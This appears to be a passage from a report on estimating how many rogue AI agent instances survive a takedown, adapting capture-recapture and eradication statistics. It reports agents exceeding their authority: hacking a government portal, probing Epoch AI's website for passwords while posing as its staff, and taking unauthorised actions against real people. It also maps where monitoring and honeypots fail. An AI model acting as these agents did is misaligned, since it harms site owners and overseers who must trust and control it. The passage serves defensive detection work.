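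A good second test would use a different kind of evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests flagging any program that looks up the address of a language model service and then starts a command shell (a program that runs typed commands). Monitoring software on the machine can record both steps, even if the agent runs only briefly. But legitimate coding agents take the same two steps, and the software can't monitor activity inside virtual machines or agents that run entirely in the cloud.

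The other remedy is to search a smaller network. Among 1,000 machines, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces one false alarm. Defenders who run a network also know what data should be leaving it. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK's AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of hacking ability. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its investigation found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs of the test.

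AISI's case is encouraging for companies that suspect a survivor on their own network, but an internet provider has much less information because it doesn't know what its customers' machines are for. If it investigated 10,000 false alarms, nearly all of those people would be innocent, and many would only have been using an AI assistant.

### Setting a lure

Defenders can set up a honeypot, a decoy that AI agents might want to visit, instead of searching millions of machines. Ordinary users have little reason to connect to it, which removes most of the innocent traffic, but many automated programs that scan the internet for weak machines will also connect.

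Palisade Research set up a honeypot in 2024 to find AI agents among ordinary bots. *Hunting for AI Hackers* explains that the team modified existing decoy servers so that the agents would behave differently from the bots. The main check is a prompt injection, a piece of text that a language model may treat as an instruction but a simple program ignores. A second check is the timing of the response.

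By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen passed the first check, or about one in 1.2 million, and three of those also passed the second. The fourteen "potential AI agents" were attempts from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than fourteen agents. The count is also too old to show how common such agents were in late 2026, and it excludes agents that ignored the injected instruction.

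A more recent lure attracted agents from the Tencent fleet. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, researchers recorded more than 2,600 attempts by these agents to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service. According to TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!*, some of the agents seemed to have found the researchers' own report about them. The researchers added invisible text to their website advertising a messaging service where agents could ask for help, and messages began arriving on 7 October.

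One agent explained that it was checking map information, then refused to describe its system further. The researchers traced all 17 message inboxes they inspected to Tencent's cloud in Hong Kong, but couldn't identify the models running the agents. They saw no activity between 8 and 14 October. Tencent may have stopped the tests, or the agents may have finished their tasks or gone elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't tell which from the lure alone.

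#### Forty agents at Epoch AI

The research organisation Epoch AI examined a group of agents more closely on 20 October 2026. Trajectory Labs, a company testing how agents behave when they can't succeed, had told them to retrieve the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and the benchmark's evaluation records.

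Epoch AI noticed AI agents attempting exploits on its website and opened a "hotline" where they could write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to an endpoint (an address where programs send requests) that it had planted on the site. It also received 487 messages, some from agents pretending to be Epoch employees. Further investigation found more than 200 attempts to reach the evaluation records. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events in October, all involving Trajectory Labs, and reports that nobody accessed private data.

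The planted endpoint worked well as a detector because real visitors had no reason to use it. It was much less useful for counting agents. Requests averaged about 910 per agent, but a site operator who saw only the requests couldn't tell 40 agents from 400 that were each a tenth as active. During further tests, which Epoch agreed to from 26 October, the endpoint received over 65,000 requests, but this doesn't mean more agents took part.

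AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* stresses that Epoch also couldn't confirm which model was behind the agents. Trajectory Labs, which had found the activity by rereading its agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. After a strike on rogue instances, there might be no company to come forward, so defenders would have to trace the visitors from their addresses and behaviour.

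#### Visitors without reliable names

Any program can claim any name, so a visitor's description of itself is poor evidence of what it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that the security company Cequence blocked 37,917 visits between May and November 2026 from bots that used the names of AI agents while looking for passwords and other secrets. Of the visits that claimed to come from Perplexity's agents, 63% were attempts to find such secrets, but this doesn't show that Perplexity's agents were responsible.

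Addresses can mislead too, because agents sometimes reach a site through another service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents used a website that opens suspicious links for security researchers. A site that an agent visited this way would receive requests from the service's address instead of the agent's. The service's records contained about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. Cable and colleagues linked at least some of this activity to agents that other researchers had attributed to OpenAI.

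Those records also showed agent activity by 6 March, at least two months before the incidents already public. Nobody seems to have recognised it at the time, and some of the sites that OpenAI's agents wrote to had no active owner to notice them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* mentions a wiki that a chemistry teacher set up in 2008.

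#### Why a lure can't count the rest

If N instances survive and each has a probability q of approaching the lure while defenders watch it, the expected number of visitors is Nq. Three visitors could be all of three survivors or 1% of 300. Defenders can't tell these cases apart without knowing q, and they can't learn q from the instances that stay away. If twenty instances survive and q is 1%, the chance that none of them visits is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

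The value of q depends heavily on what the instances are trying to do. Trajectory Labs' agents went to Epoch's website because their task concerned Epoch's benchmark. If another organisation had put the same planted endpoint on its own site that day, it would probably have recorded none of them. Judas goats and Judas carp worked because the surviving animals sought company, but nobody knows what a surviving AI instance would seek.

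An instance might also recognise the lure. On 23 October, after Trajectory Labs had moved its tests to a copy of Epoch's website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Defenders could estimate q by giving harmless test agents goals that a rogue instance would be likely to have and counting how many approach the lure. As with planted copies, the estimate would probably be too high for instances that had survived a strike.

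## Turning search results into an estimate of survivors

A strike destroys only the instances that defenders can find, so the survivors are mostly ones their methods are bad at finding. Suppose 1,000 instances are running, and a sweep has a 95% chance of finding each of 900 but only a 5% chance of finding each of the other 100, perhaps because those run on unmonitored machines. On average, the sweep finds 855 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the defenders destroy all 860, then 45 of the first group and 95 of the second survive.

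The defenders don't know there are two groups. They know only that the first sweep found 86% of the instances, perhaps because they had a good count beforehand. A second sweep finds 47.5 on average. They divide this by 0.86 and conclude that about 55 instances remained after the first sweep, when there were actually 140.

| Sweep | Present before it | Share that are hard to find | Found | Average chance of being found | Left |
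|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 860 | 86% | 140 |
| 2 | 140 | 68% | 47.5 | 34% | 92.5 |
| 3 | 92.5 | 98% | 6.7 | 7% | 85.9 |
| 4 | 85.9 | Nearly 100% | 4.4 | 5% | 81.5 |

The search method stays the same in every row, but its average success rate falls because each sweep removes the instances that the method finds most easily. The table leaves out any copying between sweeps, so the real number of survivors could be higher.

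### Estimating from a falling catch

Defenders who have no success rate to start from can estimate one from the catches themselves. Suppose every instance has the same chance p of being found in each sweep. The first sweep of N instances then finds c₁ = Np, and the second finds c₂ = N(1 − p)p. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − p, and it follows that

$$\hat N=\frac{c_1^2}{c_1-c_2}$$

Ecologists call this a removal estimate. With catches of 860 and 47.5, it gives an original population of 910. The defenders have already destroyed 907.5, so they would think about 3 were left, when there are about 93. Allowing for chance variation wouldn't reveal the error, because seven more or fewer catches in the second sweep would change the estimate of survivors by only about one.

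If every instance were equally easy to find, the third sweep should find 2.6 and the fourth 0.1, but they find 6.7 and 4.4. When catches stop falling, it suggests that some instances are rarely found by the search. The catches don't show how many such instances there are, since four per sweep could mean 80 instances with a 5% chance each of being found or 400 with a 1% chance. The removal formula can't give a useful estimate from such small numbers. It gives an infinite population for two catches of four, and a negative one for a catch of four followed by five.

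Hunters of feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, California, eventually could find no more pigs, and managers had to decide whether the pigs were gone or had become better at escaping. *Quantifying eradication success* (Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison, 2009) addressed this problem with a catch-effort model, which extends the removal estimate to hunts of unequal length. The model estimates both the original number of pigs and the chance of finding one per unit of hunting effort. It assumes that this chance stays constant and that the population changes only through removals. If pigs learn to avoid hunters, the chance of finding them falls and the model estimates too few survivors, as in the table above.

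*Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* applies similar reasoning to two sites where surveyors used sticky traps during a pesticide campaign. Over 59 months they caught 1,164 ants at one site and 3,565 at the other. The model estimated the chance of detecting an ant at 27.9% (95% interval 26.8% to 28.7%) and the original numbers at about 1,400 and 4,200. The interval is narrow, but the model uses a single probability for all the ants, so the interval is weak evidence about a nest that no trap could reach.

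The removal formula applies only when the same search is repeated on the same population, so a falling number of finds is not enough to justify using it. The searches in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found fewer new serious incidents each time, but the formula doesn't apply to them because each search covered a different set of transcripts.

### Comparing two lists

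Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two searches. Defenders make one list of instances, leave them running, and make a second list using a different method. If the second search finds 30 instances and 12 of them are on the first list, the first search presumably found about 40% of the population. If the first list has 40 instances, the population is about 100.

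Statisticians usually prefer a slightly different version, the Chapman formula, which is less biased when the numbers are small and still gives an answer when there is no overlap. With n₁ and n₂ instances on the two lists and m on both,

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

Here it gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1 ≈ 97. The two searches found 58 different instances between them, so about 39 remain unseen. The usual 95% range for the total is about 65 to 129, which is wide because only 12 instances are on both lists.

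The formula assumes that the searches are independent, that every instance is equally easy to find, and that no instances appear or disappear between searches. Defenders must also recognise when both searches have found the same instance, and neither list can contain false alarms. In each row below, the true number of instances is 100.

| What goes wrong | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimate |
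|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 12 | 97 |
| The second search follows leads from the first | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| The second search avoids places the first covered | 40 | 30 | 6 | 181 |
| Half the instances are easy for both searches and half are hard | 40 | 30 | 18 | 66 |
| New instances replace half the old ones between searches | 40 | 30 | 6 | 181 |
| Defenders fail to recognise half the matches | 40 | 30 | 6 | 181 |
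| Each list includes ten false alarms | 50 | 40 | 12 | 160 |

The estimate will be too low if something makes the lists overlap too much, and too high if something makes them overlap too little. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. If the population gains instances but loses none between the searches, the formula estimates its size at the time of the second search. Having some instances that are easier to find than others doesn't bias the estimate if an instance's visibility to one search is unrelated to its visibility to the other.

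When searching for software, there is a serious risk of failing to recognise the same machine on two lists. Machines in the Torpig botnet changed internet addresses so often that two lists of the same machines could share few addresses.

Capture-recapture doesn't solve the original problem either. If two independent searches of the 1,000 instances each find 860, about 812.5 will be on both lists, and the estimate is again 910. The two methods agree because the difference between the two catches in the removal example, also 812.5, equals the number that two such searches would both find. Both calculations rest on the same false assumption, so getting 910 from both doesn't confirm the estimate.

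### Adding more lists

*drpop* (2021), which describes software for these calculations, explains that two lists can't give a total without an assumption about how they depend on each other. The data contain nothing about instances that neither search found. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) identifies two common ways of making up for this missing information.

One is to divide the population into groups whose members are about equally easy to find, and to assume that the searches are independent within each group. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) calculates the share found in each group as

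$$\gamma=\frac{q_{12}}{q_1q_2}$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the found instances that are on each list, and q₁₂ is the share on both. In the example with 58 instances, this is (12/58) / (40/58 × 30/58) = 0.58, which again implies a total of 100. Defenders could do this separately for cloud machines, home computers and agents on hosted models.

Grouping would remove the bias in the 1,000-instance example if the defenders could tell the groups apart. But each of the two searches would find about five of the 100 hard instances, with an average overlap of 0.25. Usually no hard instance would be on both lists, and the Chapman formula would then estimate 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 hard instances.

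The other approach uses three or more lists and a log-linear model, which allows pairs of searches to depend on each other. With three lists, it assumes that the dependence between any two is the same among instances on the third list as among those not on it. If n₁₁₀ is the number on the first two lists but not the third, and so on, the number on none is

$$\hat n_{000}=\frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}$$

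Suppose 8 instances are on all three lists, the three pairs of lists share another 10, 8 and 6, and 20, 15 and 12 are on only one list. The formula gives an estimate of 60 unseen instances, which brings the total to 139 with the 79 already found. Comparing the lists two at a time, assuming each pair is independent, gives totals of only 95 to 100.

*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows mathematically how the estimated total depends on both the chosen constraint and the data. Defenders should therefore publish estimates under several plausible assumptions, though even that range may be too narrow. In the 1,000-instance example, three searches would leave about 86 instances unseen, but the log-linear formula would estimate 3.

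#### When only a minimum is possible

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that gives a lower bound when some targets are harder to find than others. It uses the number of instances that appear on exactly one list, f₁, and the number that appear on exactly two, f₂. With t searches of similar quality,

$$\text{unseen}\ \ge\ \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The number of instances found only once is the best available guide to the number never found. The formula gives about the true number of unseen instances if all instances are equally easy to find, and an underestimate if they aren't.

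After three searches of the 1,000 instances, about 20 would have appeared exactly once and 123 exactly twice, which gives a lower bound of about 1 unseen instance. This bound is correct but useless, because 86 instances are still unseen. After ten searches, about 31.5 would have appeared once and 7.5 twice, nearly all of them from the hard group. The bound is then 60, almost exactly the number still unseen.

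The defenders would have to leave the instances running through all ten searches, which is dangerous. The result would also stay at 60 if there were another 100 instances that no search could find. False alarms are a worse problem because they make the supposed minimum too high. If each of the ten searches added ten false alarms that no other search repeated, the formula would give more than 1,000 unseen instances.

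*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) recommends counting only the individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, because it is generally impossible to estimate how many have a chance close to zero. This is sensible advice for defenders, who could report after two sweeps, for example, that about 3 instances remain of the kind a sweep usually finds, plus an unknown number that are harder to find. A planner who read only "about 3 remain" would not prepare for the others.

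### The lists of websites used by OpenAI's agents

Outside searches for OpenAI's agents produced totals that can't be turned into an estimate without knowing how many websites the searches had in common, which the totals don't show. Andrew Yoon, who counted 18 websites, said there was almost certainly more activity, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*. Sydney Von Arx's group counted 23. If these were independent lists with 16 sites in common, the Chapman formula would give an estimated total of 26. With five in common, it would give 75.

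The lists weren't independent either, because many investigators started from the same wiki. According to Axios, for example, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the first group's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. Satter and Seetharaman describe Von Arx's figure as a tally of credible finds, so it may already include other people's discoveries.

Kenneth DeGraff's searches may have been more independent, because an agent could leave the traces he followed without posting on a wiki. Nolan reports that DeGraff traced agents through access keys that people had left exposed online and the agents had reused to get FBI crime statistics. DeGraff also linked agents to Vanderbilt University, where a public statistics page had recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news address.

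OpenAI's records would make the best second list because the company searched its own runs, and an internal review can evidently find cases that outsiders miss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes an agent that broke into an Australian government statistics portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August after a review covering "billions" of runs, and the agency that ran the portal learned of it from OpenAI in September.

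The comparison would work only if both sides fixed their lists before sharing them. Shortly after Reuters reported on the additional sites, the University of Toronto said OpenAI had now contacted it about possible activity on its site. If OpenAI used outsiders' reports to decide where to look, the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

Both sides would also have to count the same thing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general spoke in November of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, while the company's disclosure page had listed 19 in mid-October. Neither figure counts surviving instances, and the difference between them could reflect new discoveries, different definitions, or both.

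### What a clean search proves

Pest managers often declare an animal eradicated after two years without a detection, and a weed after three to five. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, criticise such rules because the waiting time is arbitrary and takes no account of what a wrong decision would cost. They instead calculate the probability that the species is absent. This depends on the probability of absence before the search, a, and on the surveillance sensitivity, S, which is the chance that the search would have found a survivor:

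$$P(\text{absent}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)(1-S)}$$

The formula assumes no false positives, and managers usually calculate S for a single surviving animal or group because that is the hardest case. In examples from Ramsey and colleagues, a manager who is 90% sure that a campaign worked needs a search with a sensitivity of 53% to become 95% sure, and 91% to become 99% sure. A manager who starts at 50% needs a sensitivity of about 90% to become 91% sure.

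Suppose defenders think there is a 50% chance that one rogue instance survives. If a search with 80% sensitivity finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 17%. If a second, independent search with the same sensitivity also finds nothing, it falls to 4%. But if the second search would miss exactly the same instances as the first, the chance stays at 17%.

The starting probability of a survivor matters as much as the search. Ramsey and colleagues compare two identical islands where managers poisoned rats. The bait covered all of one island but left large gaps on the other. If the same survey finds no rats on either, managers should be more confident that the first is clear. The researchers suggest taking the starting figure from experts, simulations of the control campaign, or the record of similar campaigns. One database of island eradications lists 1,081 successes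 among more than 1,550 events. Defenders have no such record for strikes on rogue AI, so they should show how the answer changes with the starting figure. If a search with 80% sensitivity finds nothing, the chance of a survivor is 17% for defenders who started at 50%, but 64% for those who started at 90%.

Finding no survivors can also be a sign that the search failed. If defenders had strong reasons to expect twenty independent survivors, a working search with 80% sensitivity would almost certainly find at least one. If the search finds none, they should suspect a fault, such as a scanner that can't open the files or a log that has stopped recording.

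#### Ten clean companies

Managers often divide a large area into zones and clear them one at a time. If they declare each of ten zones free at 95% confidence, the chance that all ten declarations are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The same would apply to ten cloud companies that each reported having no surviving instances, if their errors were independent. For 95% confidence in all ten, each would need to be about 99.5% sure.

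Ramsey and colleagues recommend continuing cheap surveillance in the cleared zones, because any survivors should multiply and become easier to find. Software could multiply in the same way. Suppose one instance survives and the population doubles every five days, while defenders search on days 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 with a 5% chance of finding each instance. They get 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 chances to find an instance, which gives them an 80% chance of finding at least one. A single copy that never runs gives them only five chances, so they would find it just 23% of the time, even if the 5% detection rate still applied. Clean searches are therefore much better evidence against a growing population than against a dormant copy, but a growing population would reach 16 instances by day 20 while defenders gathered that evidence.

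### Why repeating a search may not help

In 2013 Dean Anderson and colleagues published a model for judging whether a disease has died out in wild animals. It calculates sensitivity from a map. *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand* (Nugent, Gormley and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework of the same kind, called "Proof of Freedom", which New Zealand uses to judge whether an area is free of tuberculosis.

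The model divides the area into small squares and estimates the chance of detecting a survivor in each one. For a trap at distance x from the centre of an animal's range, a common formula is

$$g(x)=g_0\,e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where g₀ is the chance of detection at the centre and σ determines how quickly it falls with distance. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication* applies the model to Argentine ants with squares one metre wide and baited vials two metres apart. A vial can detect ants in neighbouring squares, but far enough away its chance of doing so is close to zero, however often the surveyors check it.

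The last step is to weight each square by how likely a survivor is to be there. If r is that likelihood and d is the chance of detection in the square, then for a single survivor

$$S=\sum_i r_i d_i$$

Software has no comparable distance, but defenders could use this last formula with kinds of machine instead of squares. Suppose a survivor has a 50% chance of being on a rented cloud machine, where searches find 80% of instances; a 40% chance of being on a compromised private machine, where they find 30%; and a 10% chance of being on a disconnected disk, where they find none. The overall sensitivity is 0.40 + 0.12 = 52%. If the chance of survival was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 32%. If the chances are instead 20% for a cloud machine, 40% for a private machine and 40% for a disconnected disk, finding nothing lowers it only to 42%.

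#### The limit set by coverage

Let c be the chance that the survivor is in a place the search covers and d the chance of finding it there. After k independent searches of the same places, the chance of having missed it is

$$M=(1-c)+c(1-d)^k$$

More searches reduce the second term but not the first. The table starts from a 50% chance of one survivor and uses d = 0.8.

| Clean searches | Chance of a survivor, full coverage | Chance of a survivor, 70% coverage |
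|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 23.4% |
| Unlimited | Nearly 0% | 23.1% |

If searches cover only 70% of the places where a survivor could be, repeating them can't bring the chance that there is one below 0.3/1.3, or 23%. To reach 5%, the defenders would have to cover about 95% of those places, even with a perfect test. After the first two searches, they therefore gain much more by spending money on access to new places than on a third search. A 5% chance that the whole method doesn't work has the same effect as a 5% gap in coverage.

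Coverage has to be measured as the share of survivors in the places searched, which can be very different from the share of instances that were there before the strike. Suppose 900 of 1,000 instances run at companies that cooperate and 100 at companies that refuse. A strike kills 99% of the first group and none of the second, leaving 9 survivors at the cooperating companies and 100 at the others. A search of the cooperating companies then covers only about 8% of the survivors, even though those companies ran 90% of the original instances.

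The island example is more hopeful than the rogue AI problem because a manager can walk into the gap where nobody spread bait and look for rats. A company that refused to take part in a strike will probably refuse a search too.

### Combining cloud, machine and network searches

The three kinds of search overlap, because network monitoring can find instances on both cloud and private machines, places the other two also search. All three can miss an instance if it is outside the cooperating companies, on a private computer that nobody checks, and on a network that nobody monitors.

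| Search | Where defenders can know the coverage | Where they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Accounts at companies that share complete records | Other companies, resold access, copies outside the cloud |
| Checks of machines | An organisation with a full list of its equipment | Private computers and disconnected disks |
| Network traffic | Networks whose operators keep complete records | Other networks, and copies that send nothing |

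Capture-recapture works poorly with provider records and network traffic if both searches look for heavy use. An instance that does little work will be missing from both lists, so the estimate will be too low. For agents on hosted models, the developer's log and the network record may describe the same requests. Investigators can then use the second list to find entries missing from the first, but they will learn little from it about instances that made no requests.

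Inspecting a random sample of disks and monitoring traffic should be closer to independent, because a disk check doesn't depend on how much an instance communicates. Both methods could still miss the same instances if defenders used them only at well-run companies. Defenders should choose machines at random from a complete list and compare the results separately for each kind of machine. This would be practical inside one organisation but hardly possible across the internet.

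Two teams can also search the same records independently if neither sees the other's leads. According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. They will study how its models behave and how well its monitoring works, not count escaped instances, but similar access could let a second team search after a strike. This second search would test whether the first team had missed something in OpenAI's records, but it would not cover machines outside the company.

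#### Planted instances

Defenders can measure some of these numbers before a strike by setting up an environment isolated from outside systems and running harmless test instances there that cannot copy themselves. The test set could include busy and quiet instances, changed weight files, agents running on an imitation of a hosted model, and dormant copies. Each type needs its own detection rate, because if nine tenths of the planted instances are easy to find, the average will be as misleading as the 86% at the start of this section.

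The same experiment can show whether two searches tend to miss the same instances. Suppose each finds 80 of 100 planted instances. If the searches are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, their combined sensitivity is 85% instead of 96%. If the chance of a survivor was 50% before the searches and both find nothing, it would then fall to 13% rather than 4%. As with positive controls in provider records, only a large number of planted instances can support a claim of very high sensitivity.

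A sealed test can't show where real survivors are or give a detection rate for kinds of instance that nobody thought to plant. Defenders should apply its results only to survivors of a tested type in a searched place, and separately estimate the probability that a survivor would fall outside that group. If they put that probability at 20% and the starting chance of a survivor at 50%, the chance of a survivor after clean searches is still at least about 17%, even if the test found every planted instance.

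### When the answer is a count

Defenders can reasonably report a count, with a range, when they have a complete list of the places searched, can tell when they have found the same instance twice, and have measured detection rates for each important type of instance. They might meet these conditions for one company's machines. They should not present that company's count as a count for the whole internet just because no other figure exists.

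Without those conditions, the number of distinct confirmed instances is a minimum. Chao's formula may give a higher minimum if several similar searches found overlapping sets of instances and false alarms are very rare. The searches for websites used by OpenAI's agents don't yet meet that standard, because the overlaps are unpublished and the searchers shared leads.

Sometimes defenders can estimate only whether any instances survive, not how many. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* that detecting one individual is enough to show presence, but absence is always a matter of probability. Defenders have to confirm any detection of a rogue instance, because a single alarm is often false when targets are rare. If a search finds nothing, they should report the chance of survival with the starting probability,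 sensitivity and coverage used to calculate it, such as "a 31% chance that one instance survives, starting from 50%, after one search that covered 70% of likely places and would detect 80% of instances there".

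## Deciding whether to strike again

A 31% chance that one instance survives doesn't by itself tell defenders whether to strike again. Let p be the chance that anything survives, k the chance that a second strike would destroy all of it, L the loss if it escapes for good, and C the cost of the strike. On average, striking is worthwhile when

$$p\,k\,L>C$$

With p = 0.31, k = 0.8 and a strike that costs $10 million, striking again is worth doing only if an escape would cost more than about $40 million. If the strike can't reach the survivors, k is zero and striking again isn't worth doing, however large the loss from an escape.

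### Three rules

Defenders could strike again when a search finds survivors, on a fixed schedule regardless of what searches find, or when the estimated chance that any instance survived passes a threshold.

| Rule | What defenders need to know | When it is best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The search's detection limit and the survivors' growth rate | Searches outpace growth, and strikes do serious damage | Survivors multiply before a search finds them |
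| Schedule | How many strikes are enough, and how far apart | Strikes are cheap, and past cases show what works | Strikes continue when nothing survived, or keep missing the same survivors |
| Threshold | p, k, L and C | Defenders have measured coverage and detection rates | A wrong estimate leads to a confident mistake |

According to *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, crews in Tokyo put poisoned bait in a plot if anyone had found ants there in the previous six months. This rule suited the ants, which breed once a year, because crews checked the traps every month, or twelve times per breeding cycle. If a rogue AI population doubled every five days, searching twelve times per doubling would mean a complete search every ten hours.

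Scheduling follow-up strikes in advance protects against false negatives because the strikes go ahead even if a search finds no surviving instances. But if the first strike had a 50% chance of destroying every instance, three scheduled follow-ups at $10 million each would have a 50% chance of wasting all $30 million.

The threshold rule makes the best use of evidence, including searches that find nothing. Pest managers often declare success once they are 95% or 99% sure that a species is gone. Ramsey and colleagues point out that a threshold makes the level of certainty clear but is chosen arbitrarily. The rule also fails if defenders overestimate their coverage.

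### How doctors treat leukaemia after remission

Doctors treating childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of immature white blood cells, combine a treatment schedule with a test. Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza (2024), in *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, trace the schedule back to 1948, when a drug first produced temporary remissions. Two later drugs, vincristine and prednisone, brought more than 80% of patients into complete remission, but continuing the drugs wasn't enough to keep them in remission. In a trial that began in 1967, doctors followed remission with several further stages of treatment, and more than half of the patients stayed in remission after treatment ended.

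Modern treatment still continues long after the leukaemia is no longer visible. Patients first receive several intensive courses, some of which replace earlier drugs with related ones to avoid resistance. When a German group left out one of these courses for lower-risk children, the results were significantly worse. Patients then receive maintenance treatment with daily mercaptopurine and weekly methotrexate. *Curing the Curable* calls maintenance indispensable, although nobody knows exactly why, and warns that it can cause infections and even deaths.

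*Maintenance therapy for acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Toksvang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains why maintenance usually continues for two to two and a half years after remission. Cutting total chemotherapy to 18 months or less significantly increased relapses. In 14 trials with 3,115 children, continuing maintenance for three years or more instead of two did not improve survival. About 60% of patients are cured with only one year of chemotherapy, but doctors can't reliably identify them in advance, so they knowingly overtreat many children.

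Doctors also treat parts of the body that the drugs or tests may miss. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII for childhood acute* describes an early trial in which leukaemia returned in the bone marrow of 66 patients, the central nervous system of 21 and the testicles of five. A marrow test alone could have missed many of the 26 relapses elsewhere.

#### What the residual disease test changes

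UKALL 2003, a trial in Britain and Ireland, used MRD tests to decide how intensely to treat patients aged 1 to 24. It enrolled more than 3,000 patients between October 2003 and June 2011. The MRD comparisons excluded patients who already looked high-risk for other reasons.

The low-risk patients had no detectable leukaemia after 29 days of treatment, or had some then but none by week 11. The trial randomly assigned 521 of them to one or two courses of delayed intensification, a seven-week block of strong chemotherapy. It assigned another 533 patients, who still had at least one leukaemia cell in 10,000 on day 29, to standard treatment or a stronger version with extra doses of three drugs.

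The main measure was event-free survival, the share of patients alive without a relapse or second cancer. The ASCO Post's *Initial Risk Factors and 'Time to Cure' in Childhood and Young Adult* gives the ten-year results.

| MRD group | Treatment | Patients | Event-free at 5 years | Event-free at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | One delayed intensification | 260 | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| Low risk | Two delayed intensifications | 261 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
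| High risk | Standard | 266 | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| High risk | Stronger | 267 | 89.6% | 87.1% |

Reduced treatment seems reasonable for the low-risk group. The trial set out to rule out a drop of seven percentage points, and its five-year results were compatible with a drop of up to 5.6. Eleven patients relapsed after one course and six after two, while treatment killed three patients who had two courses and none who had one. Both differences could be due to chance. The second course also caused 74 episodes of severe side effects in 45 patients.

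Among high-risk patients, stronger treatment prevented roughly one relapse, second cancer or death for every 15 people over five years. By ten years the difference had shrunk from 6.8 percentage points to 5.0 and was no longer statistically significant, so the benefit is plausible but less certain than it seemed at five years. Stronger treatment also caused more harm, including allergic reactions to one drug in 18 patients instead of two.

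The low-risk patients in UKALL 2003 skipped one course of treatment. ISRCTN's *United Kingdom childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukaemia Randomised Trial 2003* gives a total treatment time of two years for girls and three for boys, so the trial did not test whether a negative result makes it safe to stop.

Some patients may need even less treatment. *Precision medicine in acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes another trial, AIEOP-BFM ALL 2000, in which children with little or no detectable disease received either standard or reduced delayed intensification. After eight years, 92.3% of the standard group were alive and free of disease, compared with 89.2% of the reduced group. Children aged one to six and those with a particular genetic change did equally well on both treatments.

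The same test result can also mean different things in different patients. *Defining low-risk high hyperdiploidy in patients with paediatric acute lymphoblastic leukaemia* found that the best cut-off for predicting relapse was 0.03% in leukaemias with many extra chromosomes, three times the 0.01% used in UKALL 2003. Defenders would likewise need different thresholds for cloud accounts and private computers if surviving instances regrow more easily in one than in the other.

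### Why rogue AI has no proven schedule

Doctors worked out the leukaemia schedule by counting relapses across thousands of separate patients. When a shorter treatment failed, they could return to the longer one for the next patients. But nobody has carried out a strike on a self-sustaining rogue AI population, and a failed experiment could endanger far more people than those who agreed to take part.

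Defenders might struggle to use a record of past strikes because AI models change within months. By contrast, children with leukaemia still take mercaptopurine and methotrexate, a combination that doctors showed to work in 1961, though doctors continue to revise the schedule. *High-Dose Methotrexate in Children and Young Adults With ALL and Lymphoblastic Lymphoma* (Kirkwood, Goulden and colleagues, 2025) reports on the UKALL 2011 trial, which tested ways of reducing side effects and relapses in the nervous system.

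Defenders could compare schedules on sealed test instances, but they still wouldn't know when the danger had passed. In the leukaemia trial UKALL 2003, the yearly risk of relapse fell below 1% in every group about six or seven years after diagnosis, but a dormant copy of a model doesn't become less usable with time alone.

It still seems worth copying the general approach of continuing for a while after the visible targets are gone, changing methods, and using tests to decide how strong the next treatment should be.

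### When another search is worth its cost

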